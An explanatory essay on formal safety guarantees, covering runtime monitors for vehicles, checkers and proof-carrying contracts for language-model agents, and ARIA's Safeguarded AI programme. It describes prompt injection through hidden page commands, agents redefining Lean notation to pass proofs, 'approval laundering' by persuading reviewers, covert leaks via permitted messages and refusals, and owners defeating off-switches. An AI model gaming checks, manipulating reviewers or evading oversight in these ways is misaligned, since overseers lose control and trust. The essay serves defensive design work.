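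The same alarm is more useful if it comes when the road ahead is clear. The vehicle then needs half a second to react and about half a second more to slow to 8.8 m/s, so it is at risk for only about one second.

To avoid even that second of risk, the vehicle needs a warning before it reaches the ice, perhaps from a road-temperature sensor or another car. At 10 m/s and 10 metres from the ice, it can only just stop within its 20 metres of view. It travels 5 metres before the brakes act, 5 metres braking on dry road and 10 metres braking on ice. Any closer to the ice, it must be going more slowly, so the brakes must start to act by the 10-metre point. Because they take half a second to respond, the warning must arrive 5 metres before that, at least 15 metres or 1.5 seconds from the ice.

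### Learning agents inside and outside the model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) tested ModelPlex monitors on an AI that learned by trial and error to follow another car in a simulation. The AI could accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. As long as the model monitor detected no deviation from the model, the AI could choose only actions that the proof allowed.

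The researchers then ran the trained AI from 12,848 starting positions, excluding those where even full braking would end in a crash. They also repeated the experiment in an environment that violated the model's assumptions, where each step had a 5% chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Outcome | Accurate model, with monitors | Accurate model, without | Inaccurate model, with monitors | Inaccurate model, without |
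|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Kept a steady distance | 473 | 72 | 484 | 45 |

The theorem covers only the first column of results. The five crashes in the third column show that the monitored AI can cope with small surprises, but no proof limits how many crashes could occur in that case.

The AI with monitors also avoided crashes mostly by dropping back, and it lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting positions. The AI without monitors drove very poorly and crashed from more than 80% of the starting positions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the monitors enforce the rule, but weak evidence of how much they would help a competent driver.

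The algorithm's response to an alarm is more questionable. Once the model monitor detects that the model is wrong, the algorithm lets the AI take any action, on the grounds that the verified limits came from that model. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the AI for returning to situations that the model covers. Crashes then fell from 41 to 34 with the largest disturbance they tested and from 3 to 2 with the smallest. In a real car, a backup controller with even a weak guarantee would be better than letting the AI experiment freely.

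### Keeping several models at once

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a list of models instead of one, each with its own proof and monitors. The AI may take only actions that are safe according to every model still on the list, and a model leaves the list as soon as an observation contradicts it. If the true model is on the list at the start, the AI never enters an unsafe state, because observations never contradict the true model, so it stays on the list and its limits always apply.

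This could partly solve the ice problem. The braking vehicle could start with one model for dry road and one for ice, and keep to 8.8 m/s. While the road ahead is clear, it briefly tries to brake at 4 m/s². If it slows at that rate, it drops the ice model and may speed up to 11.9 m/s. If the wheels slip, it drops the dry-road model and is already at a safe speed. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm can favour such experiments, provided they are safe under every remaining model.

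They tested the method on a cruise-control task in which the car responded more or less strongly to commands than expected. It had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, compared with 204 for their 2018 method.

However, the unknown factor stayed the same throughout each run. On a road that is dry for a kilometre and then icy, the vehicle would have dropped the ice model before reaching the ice. One solution is to restore the full list of models from time to time, as the researchers did in a second simulation, in which a car crossed a junction and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The braking vehicle would then have to slow to 8.8 m/s again whenever the road might have changed.

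The method also requires at least one action that is safe according to every model on the list. If one model contains an obstacle ahead and another contains a lorry close behind that cannot stop, there may be no such action. Someone also has to think of the models. The paper includes programs that modify a model and its proof together, for example by making a stationary obstacle move in a circle, but an engineer has to choose the modifications.

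### Backups that promise less

A backup controller is most useful if it doesn't rely on the assumption that has just failed. Engineers can arrange controllers in layers, each of which assumes less than the one above but also guarantees less. The driving example by Dalrymple and colleagues follows this pattern, with a full specification for listed scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. The braking vehicle might have three layers.

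| Mode | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Braking of at least 5 m/s² and an accurate distance sensor | No collision with a stationary obstacle at up to 11.9 m/s |
| Slow | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² and an accurate distance sensor | No collision with a stationary obstacle at up to 8.8 m/s |
| Emergency stop | Brakes that work at all | The vehicle stops eventually, though it may hit something first |

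The difficulty is switching from normal mode to slow mode. The guarantee for slow mode holds only if the vehicle enters it at 8.8 m/s or less, so it doesn't initially cover a vehicle that reaches ice at 11 m/s. Engineers could limit normal mode to 8.8 m/s, but then it would offer no advantage over slow mode. Otherwise, they must either ensure an early warning or accept a short period in which only the weakest guarantee applies.

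### Permission that expires

Some failures trigger no alarm, and time-limited authorisation gives some protection against them. The machine is permitted to operate for a fixed period, and must go to a safe state when the period ends unless someone renews the permission. This suits proofs that cover a limited number of steps, such as the $n$-step guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues use as an example, because the permission can expire at the last step the proof covers.

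Suppose a hidden fault gives a machine a 1% chance of an accident each day. Over a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 97%. If operators have to inspect the machine before renewing its permission to run each day, and the inspection reveals the fault, the risk is 1%. The daily time limit doesn't reduce the risk if operators renew the permission without checking the machine.

A time limit also protects against a broken monitor. A monitor that only raises alarms goes silent when it crashes, and the machine keeps running. If the monitor has to renew the machine's permission to run every second, the machine stops soon after the monitor crashes.

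The machine must be able to reach a safe state before its time runs out. If a drone has permission to fly for 30 minutes and needs 5 minutes to get home, it has to turn back by minute 25.

### Monitors learned from data

ModelPlex needs a model that someone has written and verified. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn the probabilities in the model from simulated runs. In one example, an aircraft is about to land while vehicles move near the runway. The monitor receives only noisy camera reports of the vehicles' positions. It estimates the risk of a collision within a set number of steps and raises an alarm if the risk is above a threshold.

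The model is an interval hidden Markov model. "Hidden" means the monitor receives readings instead of the true state. As with robust shields, each probability of moving between states is a range, and the monitor reports the highest risk the ranges allow.

For example, suppose that a vehicle near the runway enters it between 10% and 30% of the time. The camera reports movement for 90% of the vehicles that enter and 20% of those that don't. After a report of movement, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the vehicle is entering at

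$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the chance before the report. This is 33% for $p = 0.1$ and 66% for $p = 0.3$. A monitor that used the midpoint, $p = 0.2$, would report 53%. With an alarm threshold of 60%, only the cautious monitor would raise the alarm.

The researchers compare their monitors with an ideal one that gets the same noisy readings but knows the true probabilities. They prove that if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, the cautious monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. To narrow the ranges, the method collects extra simulated runs in situations where the risk estimate is still vague. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor from about two-thirds of the data.

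The benchmarks included a game of snakes and ladders (101 states), robots avoiding each other (up to 2,161 states) and airport models (1,170 to 21,520 states). In one of the robot tests, a monitor built from single best estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, though usually by a small amount. The interval monitor almost never underestimated it, and it raised false alarms only slightly more often than the ideal monitor. It also did better than two methods that learn to predict risk directly from the readings, without a model.

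The results were worse in two cases that matter for real systems. When the researchers left some variables out of the snakes-and-ladders model, the interval monitor sometimes missed more dangers than the ideal one, and the convergence proof no longer applied. On the largest airport models, every method they could evaluate was far from ideal, and one set of experiments did not finish within 12 hours. All the data came from simulators, so these monitors can reproduce a simulator's mistakes.

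Computation time is less of a problem. In a robot test, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, about eleven times as long as the simpler monitor. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 20 centimetres in those 20 milliseconds.

A guarantee usually depends on several assumptions, each of which may have its own monitor. Suppose one monitor reports a 95% chance that the brakes are as good as the model assumes, and another reports a 90% chance that the distance sensor is accurate. By the union bound, the chance that both assumptions hold is at least 85%. This bound is reliable only if the monitors are calibrated, meaning that when one reports 90%, the assumption holds about nine times out of ten.

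### False alarms

Monitors that run many times a second need a very low rate of false alarms. If a monitor makes ten checks a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, it interrupts the machine 3.6 times an hour. If the assumption fails once in 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real failure. Operators may ignore the monitor or switch it off, and a car that often stops suddenly on a motorway is itself a danger.

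Some false alarms come from the way engineers derive the monitor. Fulton and Platzer note that the theorem prover may replace an exact condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. Passing the stricter test still proves safety, but a system may fail it while meeting the exact condition. Other false alarms come from treating ordinary noise as a fault. Mitsch and Platzer recommend including the expected noise in the verified model, so that only larger deviations trigger the backup. The proof then has to cover that noise, which usually requires a more cautious controller.

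Engineers can also require several failed checks in a row before the system responds. With three checks a tenth of a second apart, this adds 0.2 seconds to the detection time, or 2 metres of travel at 10 m/s. The extra checks don't help against errors that last longer than that, such as those caused by dirt on a lens.

### Assumptions that no monitor can check

Some assumptions can fail without producing anything a monitor could measure. The Signal proofs assume that the encryption is hard to break. An attacker who has broken it can copy the messages and read them elsewhere without changing anything on either phone.

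Other assumptions concern the future. A car's guarantee may assume that the driver ahead will brake no harder than a stated limit. A monitor can confirm that the driver has stayed within that limit so far, but the first violation may cause a crash. A car that relies on such an assumption needs a larger safety margin from the start.

### Monitors that share a fault with the system

A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the system it checks. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal record loses track of the obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path, and by the time the robot reacts it may be too close to stop. A monitor that relied on the same internal record would find nothing wrong, because the prediction and the record agree.

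The risk is greatest when one neural network both chooses actions and evaluates them. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together, and that a model's evaluation of another system is good evidence only if the two are sufficiently independent.

For a system with a monitor and backup, the chance of harm is at most

$$P(\text{assumption fails}) \times P(\text{monitor or backup fails} \mid \text{assumption fails}),$$

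plus whatever risk remains while the assumption holds. The second factor is easy to get wrong. Suppose the assumption about braking fails on 1% of trips, because of ice. In tests on ordinary roads, the monitor and backup fail once in 1,000 trips, which suggests a combined risk of 1 in 100,000. But if ice also covers the monitor's camera, they may fail on one icy trip in five. The true risk is then 1 in 500, or 200 times as high.

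Using a different kind of sensor for the monitor reduces this risk. A wheel-slip sensor, for instance, still works when ice covers the camera, though it gives a later warning. Engineers should also measure how often the monitor fails when the main system fails, since its record on ordinary trips may be a poor guide to this rate. The main system is designed to fail rarely, so most of the data will have to come from deliberately created faults, such as covered lenses, weakened brakes and wet or icy test tracks.

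## What can be guaranteed about today's AI agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The agent can pay a hotel only by sending a request to a payment service, so engineers can put a checker between the two, much as a shield sits between a driving AI and the brakes. The checker needs a model of the files, services, money and data flows that the request can touch. It does not need a model of how people might respond to the agent's words, which nobody could build in full.

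The specifications can be short and exact. For example, one might allow an agent to read a folder but not change it, or to send a passport scan to one consulate and nobody else. Computers already record such things, so a program can check a proposed action against the rule.

Putting the same rules in the agent's written instructions gives much weaker protection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the web pages it reads as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide commands in a page or an email, an attack called prompt injection. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, point out that a written rule such as "never deploy without approval" is only a request to the model. The four designs below enforce their rules outside the model, so the rules should hold even if an attacker controls the model.

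Suppose a family asks an agent to arrange a three-night trip for at most €2,000, and the agent wants to pay the Hotel Aurora €900 for the first night.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects an agent's plan from the material the agent reads. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes CaMeL as separating privileged planning from untrusted data and enforcing permissions whenever the agent uses a tool.

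For the trip, the plan would come from the family's request alone: search for hotels, compare them and pay for one. If a hotel's web page contains a hidden command to email the family's passport to a stranger, the command arrives as data, which can't add a step to the plan but can still affect existing steps. The page supplies the price and perhaps the account number, so a fraudulent page could cause a payment to the wrong account. A rule about data sources can prevent this, for instance by allowing payments only to accounts the family has listed.

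The guarantee is that every call obeys the written rules, even if the model is malicious. It does not cover whether those rules prevent harm, as Ciliberto and colleagues stress. They note that FORGE, a 2026 system that also enforces written rules, assumes that every call passes through the checker and that the checker correctly observes whatever the rules refer to. CaMeL depends on the same two assumptions. For example, a rule about data sources fails if the software loses track of where an account number came from.

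The separation limits the agent most when the next step depends on what the data contain. If the user writes "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the agent can't make a plan without taking instructions from the email. It has to refuse, ask the user or give up some of the protection.

### Checking permissions with a solver

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open software for running agents, controls which programs and services an agent can use. The agent works in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside it checks each outgoing request against a policy. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let the agent read from a service but not make changes through the same interface. It also keeps the real passwords and keys outside the sandbox and adds them to a request only after the checks succeed. The family's agent could then look up hotels and contact one payment service without holding the payment credentials.

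A policy with many rules is hard to review by eye, because rules interact. *Policy Prover*, the documentation of a related tool, gives the example of a read-only folder that becomes writable through another setting. The tool turns the policy into logical constraints and uses Z3, an automated solver, to look for an action $x$ such that

$$\text{allowed}(x) \wedge \text{dangerous}(x).$$

A solution is a concrete example of a dangerous action that the policy allows. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the policy allows none of the dangerous actions the constraints describe, however many there are.

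Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) shows how easily simplifying a rule can change its meaning. A policy allows network ports 80 and 443 in production, written as "(production and port 80) or (production and port 443)". An AI agent simplifies this to "production and port 80 or port 443". Since "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. Tests that only cover production would miss the difference, but a solver that compares the two rules finds it.

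The guarantee covers the policy as the solver models it. It assumes that the supervisor interprets every rule as the solver does, and that the agent has no way around the supervisor. If a policy uses a feature that the solver doesn't model, the safe response is to reject the policy.

Engineers can run the solver before the agent starts, so this check need not delay individual actions. Much of the burden falls on people instead. When a rule blocks an agent, NVIDIA lets the agent propose a change to the policy, and the user decides whether to approve it. The solver can show what a change would permit, but if the user approves every proposal, the policy will soon stop restricting the agent.

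OpenShell's rules refer to the program, destination, method and path of a request. Such rules can limit the family's agent to one payment service, but they don't limit how much it spends there.

### A proof for every payment

Proof-carrying contracts can limit an agent's total spending. In the design that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, a contract lists clauses that must hold at every moment, such as a spending limit. For each tool call, the agent has to find and supply a proof that the call keeps to the clauses, which is harder than checking the proof. A trusted program called the Airlock holds the payment credentials, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

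Let $D(i,s,s')$ mean that, according to the model of the tool, a call with input $i$ that starts in state $s$ can pass through state $s'$. Let $C(s')$ mean that $s'$ satisfies the contract. The agent has to prove that

$$\exists s'\; D(i,s,s') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall s'\; \big(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big).$$

Without the first part, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. The second part covers every state the call can lead to, including half-finished payments and lost connections. The agent sees only part of the state, so its proof must hold for every state that fits what it sees. The proof must also allow for changes to the state while the Airlock checks it.

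The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a system for submitting Lean proofs in which AI agents had exploited changes to notation. By redefining a few symbols, an agent could turn the required statement into "true" and then supply a valid proof of it.

For a payment, the statement reduces to simple arithmetic. If $b$ is the total already reserved, $q$ is the most the new payment can cost and $B$ is the budget, the agent must prove that

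$$b + q \le B.$$

The hotel payment is the first, so the agent proves that $0 + 900 \le 2000$. The Airlock accepts the proof and writes the hotel's name, the €900 limit and a new identifier in a ledger. It does this before asking the payment provider for, say, a single-use card with a €900 limit. If the connection drops, the Airlock retries with the same identifier, so the provider doesn't issue a second card. The ledger entry stays even if no answer arrives, because the hotel may still charge the card.

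The order of these steps matters. Suppose the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, and the ledger showed €900. The agent could then ask for two €600 payments in quick succession. Each would pass, since $900 + 600 = 1500$, but together they would bring the total to €2,100.

Checking each payment against the total is also more flexible than setting a fixed limit per night. A €600 limit would keep the family within budget, but it would reject one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which cost only €1,900 altogether.

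Money can run out while the agent does nothing, so the Airlock also acts between calls. Suppose an agent rents computers for €1 a minute on a budget of €1,000, and shutting them down takes five minutes. The contract has to reserve €5 for the shutdown, as a shield reserves a car's stopping distance. The Airlock can wait ten minutes before checking again only if the bill so far is at most €985.

The main theorem covers every possible agent, including a malicious one. If its seven assumptions are true, the safety property holds in the real world at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes.

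| Assumption | What it means for the hotel payment |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements |
| Coverage | The tool's model includes everything that can happen to the ledger during a payment |
| Start and control | The contract starts within budget, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the payment whose proof it checked |
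| Fidelity | The ledger remains a correct upper limit on what the provider can charge |
| Adequacy | If the ledger is within budget, so are the actual charges |
| Isolation | The agent cannot pay anyone or change the ledger except through the Airlock |

None of the seven is about what the agent wants or how it reasons, so the family could switch to another AI model without repeating the safety argument. Ciliberto and colleagues also formalised the design in Lean.

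The paper does not measure how many tasks an agent can complete under such a contract or how long the proofs take, and leaves this to later work. For budgets, the delay is probably small because existing software can prove the inequalities involved automatically. Clauses about hidden information could be much harder to prove, and an agent can't act without a proof. The paper sensibly recommends that any evaluation report completed tasks alongside violations, since a system that rejected every request would commit no violations.

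### When a payment within budget still loses money

The ledger is a record kept by the Airlock, while the family cares about its bank account. For each payment $j$, let $r_j$ be the amount in the ledger, $u_j$ the limit on the card and $a_j$ the amount that the hotel actually charges. The safety argument needs

$$a_j \le u_j \le r_j.$$

The total charged is then at most the total in the ledger, which the proofs keep within €2,000. The Airlock can ensure that $u_j \le r_j$ by recording each limit before it asks for the card. But $a_j \le u_j$ depends on the payment provider. If the provider adds a 3% currency fee on top of the limit, the family could pay €2,060 even though every proof is correct and the ledger never exceeds the budget.

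Once engineers know about the fee, they can include it in the amount that the Airlock records. But to stop a charge that needs no card, such as an old subscription on the same account, the provider would have to refuse any charge that the Airlock had not authorised.

Even when all the inequalities hold, the family can lose up to €2,000. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent could spend the whole budget on a useless trip. Or the hotel might cancel a booking after confirming it. The Airlock can check that a confirmation came from the booking service, but this doesn't show that the hotel will honor the booking.

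The theorem therefore limits the charges to one account, which is useful when an attacker may control the agent. It does not show that the money was well spent or that the agent caused no losses elsewhere.

### Approvals that work only once

Some rules concern the order and number of actions rather than amounts. For example, the family might want to approve each payment. If the software records only that the family has approved, an attacker could reuse that approval for a second payment.

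Gu and Zhu prevent this with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. Each approval produces one mark, and each payment consumes one. If there are no marks at the start, the number left is

$$\text{approvals} - \text{payments} \ge 0,$$

so the agent can never make more payments than the family has approved. A mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of what the family approved, which stops the agent from using the approval for a different payment.

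Before an action runs, software translates the model's request into an action in the net and checks its details, such as whether the payee is on an approved list. The net must also contain the marks the action requires. Finally, a supervisor must permit the action, based on a set of safe states calculated much as for a shield. The calculation allows for events that nobody can prevent, such as a failed test or a sudden emergency, and excludes states from which the agent could never finish.

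The main example is an agent that releases new software. After an incident, the company freezes all releases, and nothing may go live until the freeze ends. In one version of the net, a release that has started goes live automatically. An incident could always happen before it went live, so the calculation showed that no safe supervisor could ever let a release start. Gu and Zhu then added a separate "publish" step that the supervisor can refuse. With this change, 30 of the 32 possible states were acceptable, and the agent could release software. The calculation revealed a fault in the release process that a better AI model could not have fixed.

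The test of the net used a script in place of a live model and ran 10,000 simulated releases at each setting. The script sometimes acted too early, and at some settings an injected command made it try to deploy immediately up to half the time. With the net in place, no unauthorised releases occurred and the script completed every task. Besides the injected requests, the net blocked about 1.5 legitimate but premature requests per release.

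For comparison, the researchers simulated a classifier designed to detect injected commands. Even without any injections, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised release, because the classifier did not check for honest mistakes.

The absence of unauthorised releases follows from the design, since a release needs an approval mark. The perfect completion rate is less informative because the script carried on after each refusal, whereas a language model might give up or keep repeating the same request.

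Repeated requests can make a permissive supervisor surprisingly expensive. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or first enter a harmless intermediate state, and half of its first requests are to enter. Once there, 99% of its requests are for a forbidden action. A supervisor that lets it enter needs an average of 51 calls to the model per task:

$$1 + \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 51.$$

A stricter supervisor that blocks the intermediate state needs only $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. So blocking as little as possible at each step can hinder the agent more overall.

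Gu and Zhu show how to calculate the supervisor that uses the fewest calls, given an estimate of what the agent will request. In the release example, if 90% of the agent's requests after the tests but before the security scan are premature attempts to deploy, running the scan first cuts the average number of extra refusals from 4.4 to 1.2. If the estimate is wrong, the supervisor is still safe but may waste calls. In one case, a bad estimate led to 100 calls where the permissive supervisor would have needed two.

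### Four conditions for safety in the running system

The Petri net is a model, so its guarantee applies to the real system only under certain conditions. Gu and Zhu prove that the running system never reaches an unsafe state if the supervisor is safe in the net and four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The marks at the start match the real situation |
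| Step simulation | Every action or event changes the net in the same way as it changes the real system |
| Safety reflection | Every unsafe situation in the real system appears as a forbidden state in the net |
| Complete mediation | No consequential action bypasses the checks, and every relevant outside event reaches the net |

The proof is by induction. The net and the system match at the start, and every step keeps them matched. The net never enters a forbidden state, so the system never enters an unsafe one.

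Gu and Zhu give an example for each condition to show why it is needed. In the example for step simulation, the translating software confuses two databases. The agent asks to delete the production database, which holds the company's live data, but the software translates this as deleting the test copy. The net allows deleting the test copy, so the request passes and the company loses its live data. The other three conditions can hold in this case, and a stricter proof about the net would not help. Gu and Zhu consider this translation the part most likely to contain errors in practice.

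Complete mediation depends partly on isolation. A sandbox can prevent the agent from acting on its own, but it can't ensure that the net reflects an outside event, such as an incident that freezes releases. The software may have to check the current status in the incident system before each release.

Isolation can fail. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents in which test environments that were supposed to be closed were connected to the internet, so its models' actions affected real systems.

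A theorem that assumed a closed environment would have given no assurance about those tests. Ciliberto and colleagues explain that a better model of the tools cannot make up for such a gap, because if the agent can change the world without going through the Airlock, the real situation may become unsafe while the records stay the same. If engineers instead assumed that the agent might do anything at any time, they could prove almost no action safe. So they have to test the isolation itself, for example by trying to reach outside services from within the sandbox before the agent starts.

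Isolation also has an exception, because many agents send everything they read to a language model on another company's computers. That company receives the family's private information even if the Airlock checks every tool call, so the contract has to either list the company as a permitted recipient or require a model that runs elsewhere.

### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can do harm without breaking any of these rules. Gu and Zhu's net limits when an agent may submit a software change, but it does not show whether the change contains a back door. A permitted message can also carry a secret. Even a refusal can reveal information, because an attacker can have the agent attempt a protected action and then report in a permitted message whether it failed.

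Human approval doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that can write to its reviewer may persuade the reviewer to approve something harmful. Gu and Zhu call this approval laundering. The theorem still holds in such a case because the approval recorded in the net is genuine.

Persuasion and harmful advice are harder to specify than payments because no ledger records the harm. Advice to stop taking a medicine can help one person and kill another, and the agent may lack the information to tell them apart.

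People also disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. A doctor who urges a patient to quit smoking and a salesperson who urges a customer to take out a loan may use the same techniques. A formal specification would have to settle such disagreements in advance. Gopinath notes that people and institutions still have to choose legitimate limits.

Ciliberto and colleagues offer a partial workaround. The parties to a contract can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdicts as true. In the travel contract, the expert rates hotels, and the agent may book only those that score at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock keeps the first rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one.

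An expert could judge in the same way whether each message is manipulative. The proof would then guarantee that every message the agent sent had passed the agreed test. This is useful because an attacker who controlled the agent could not skip the test. But experiments would have to show whether the test recognises manipulation. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that someone could write a hotel description to win a good rating for a bad hotel, and a manipulative message could similarly fool the expert.

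A contract may affect people who are not parties to it. For example, two companies could use a perfectly enforced agreement to coordinate against their customers. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts, but institutions would again have to decide which agreements to forbid.

A specification also has to cover what the agent must be able to do. Gopinath writes this as

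$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max},$$

where $L_{\min}$ contains the behaviours that the system must be capable of, $L_{\text{system}}$ those it can actually produce and $L_{\max}$ those it is permitted to produce. An agent that refuses every request satisfies the upper limit but is useless. For the family's trip, both limits are fairly easy to write, since the agent must be able to book three nights and must not spend more than €2,000. For medical advice, the lower limit would have to include frank answers about dangerous doses, which a nurse needs to prevent an overdose and someone else could use to cause one.

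## Are partial guarantees worth funding if the full plan never succeeds?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Partway through, ARIA gave up the most ambitious part of the plan and put the money into tools and cybersecurity. The case for the programme therefore now depends largely on whether partial guarantees are worth paying for on their own.

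### How ARIA changed its plan

The 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a checking layer between a powerful AI and the world. If the AI proposed a way to run an electricity network, for example, the gatekeeper would let the proposal through only with a proof that it met a safety specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) described a toolkit of such safety measures for any frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). According to Ammann, ARIA also hoped a successful demonstration would build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

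ARIA set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. It offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. ARIA cancelled the main award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon appear in ordinary models anyway. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

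Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gave a second reason in the May 2026 plan: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA had started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this had turned out to be false.

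| Part of the plan | 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route to safety | Developers deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Critical systems withstand attacks, including attacks by AI |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a specialised team | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Tools | Languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | The same, for a wider range of systems |
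| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

ARIA cancelled the award before anyone had won it, and neither reason was that gatekeepers don't work, so the decision isn't evidence for or against the technical idea. Faster progress in AI even makes part of the original plan easier, because general-purpose models can now write many of the proofs.

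The political reason is more damaging to the full plan. A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI that passes through it, so a developer who skips it can cause the same harm as before. The full plan therefore needs what Gu and Zhu call complete mediation, applied to every AI developer in the world, and better proofs cannot provide that. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could check compliance with many possible AI agreements without speculative new technology, in some cases with existing hardware, although other agreements would need major investment. If that is right, the main obstacle is that too few governments are willing to act.

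Much of the technical programme remains. Ammann still wants a common framework for uncertain world models. Specifications could still set an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Combining a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller is still a possible later application. ARIA let its existing projects on physical systems run to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of them, which studied medicine supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains.

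### What became of the early products

In 2023 and 2024, supporters of provable safety named several products they thought could come early, including secure software, chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, remote off-switches, tamper-evident sensors, and screening of DNA orders. Secure software is far ahead of the rest because of the proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries.

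Omohundro predicted that AI would soon produce systems with verified safety proofs quickly and cheaply, and argued that people should prepare for it. This has largely happened for small pieces of software. Omohundro also wanted proofs for the hardware that AI runs on, where the obstacles are different.

Take a chip that works only in a permitted region. Part of the problem suits a proof very well. If a server sends the chip a random number and receives a signed reply $t$ seconds later, the chip can be no further away than

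$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is within 300 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but cannot send it faster than light. The world model here is one law of physics, so it is about as reliable as a model can be.

However, the argument assumes that the key used to sign the reply has never left the chip. If the owner extracts the key and puts it in a cheap device beside the server, the chip can be anywhere. Keeping the key inside requires hardware that resists drilling, freezing and attempts to read its power use. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still listed such hardware among its suggested projects. The proposed module would run AI models, protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give outsiders cryptographic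 evidence of what it was running (attestation). The agenda adds that someone must decide early who creates, holds and replaces the keys, which is both a political and a technical question.

A time-limited chip needs the same protected hardware. It stops unless it receives a signed renewal, so unplugging its network cable only makes it stop sooner. A chip with a remote off-switch keeps running until it receives a stop message, so its owner could defeat the switch by unplugging the cable. Any guarantee about an off-switch therefore has to assume that the message arrives, even though the person the switch is meant to restrain may control the cable.

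| Product | State by late 2026 | What a proof covers or could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Secure software | In use, with many new proofs in 2026 | Stated properties of particular programs |
| Geofenced or time-limited AI chips | Protected hardware still a research proposal | The location or expiry rule, if the key stays secret |
| Remote off-switches | Easy for a cooperative owner; hard to impose on an unwilling one | What the chip does once the message arrives |
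| Tamper-evident sensors | Seals and signed images exist | The signature, but not the scene in front of the sensor |
| DNA-order screening | In use at many suppliers | That the program blocks every listed sequence |

Sensors and DNA screening can be useful with little help from proofs. Nuclear inspectors have used tamper-indicating seals and cameras for decades, and some ordinary cameras now sign their photographs. A proof could show that nobody altered a signed image without the key, but not that the camera was pointing at a real scene rather than a picture on a screen.

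Many DNA suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, and it would be fairly easy to prove that the comparison has no bugs. But in 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past screening software then in use. Such orders would get through because the list is too narrow, even if the comparison were proved correct. Biologists can widen the list, which would probably do more for safety than the proof.

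For most of these products, making proofs easier to produce removes only a minor obstacle. Hardware engineers, biologists and governments have most of the remaining work to do. A funder who wants AI chips with enforceable limits should spend most of the money on physical protection and on attempts to break it.

Some designers are trying to fit verified parts into larger security plans. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that could run AI models while protecting them from the most capable national intelligence services. The design divides the facility into zones, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols wherever information crosses between zones. It makes sense to use proofs there, because the whole design depends on those few crossings.

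### What partial results offer a funder

Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a demonstration for the new programme. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to connect their equipment with dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet. A firewall at each end could accept only correctly formed messages from the holder of the right key. The model would have to cover network traffic and the firewall's processor, but not the power grid behind it or the attacker's motives.

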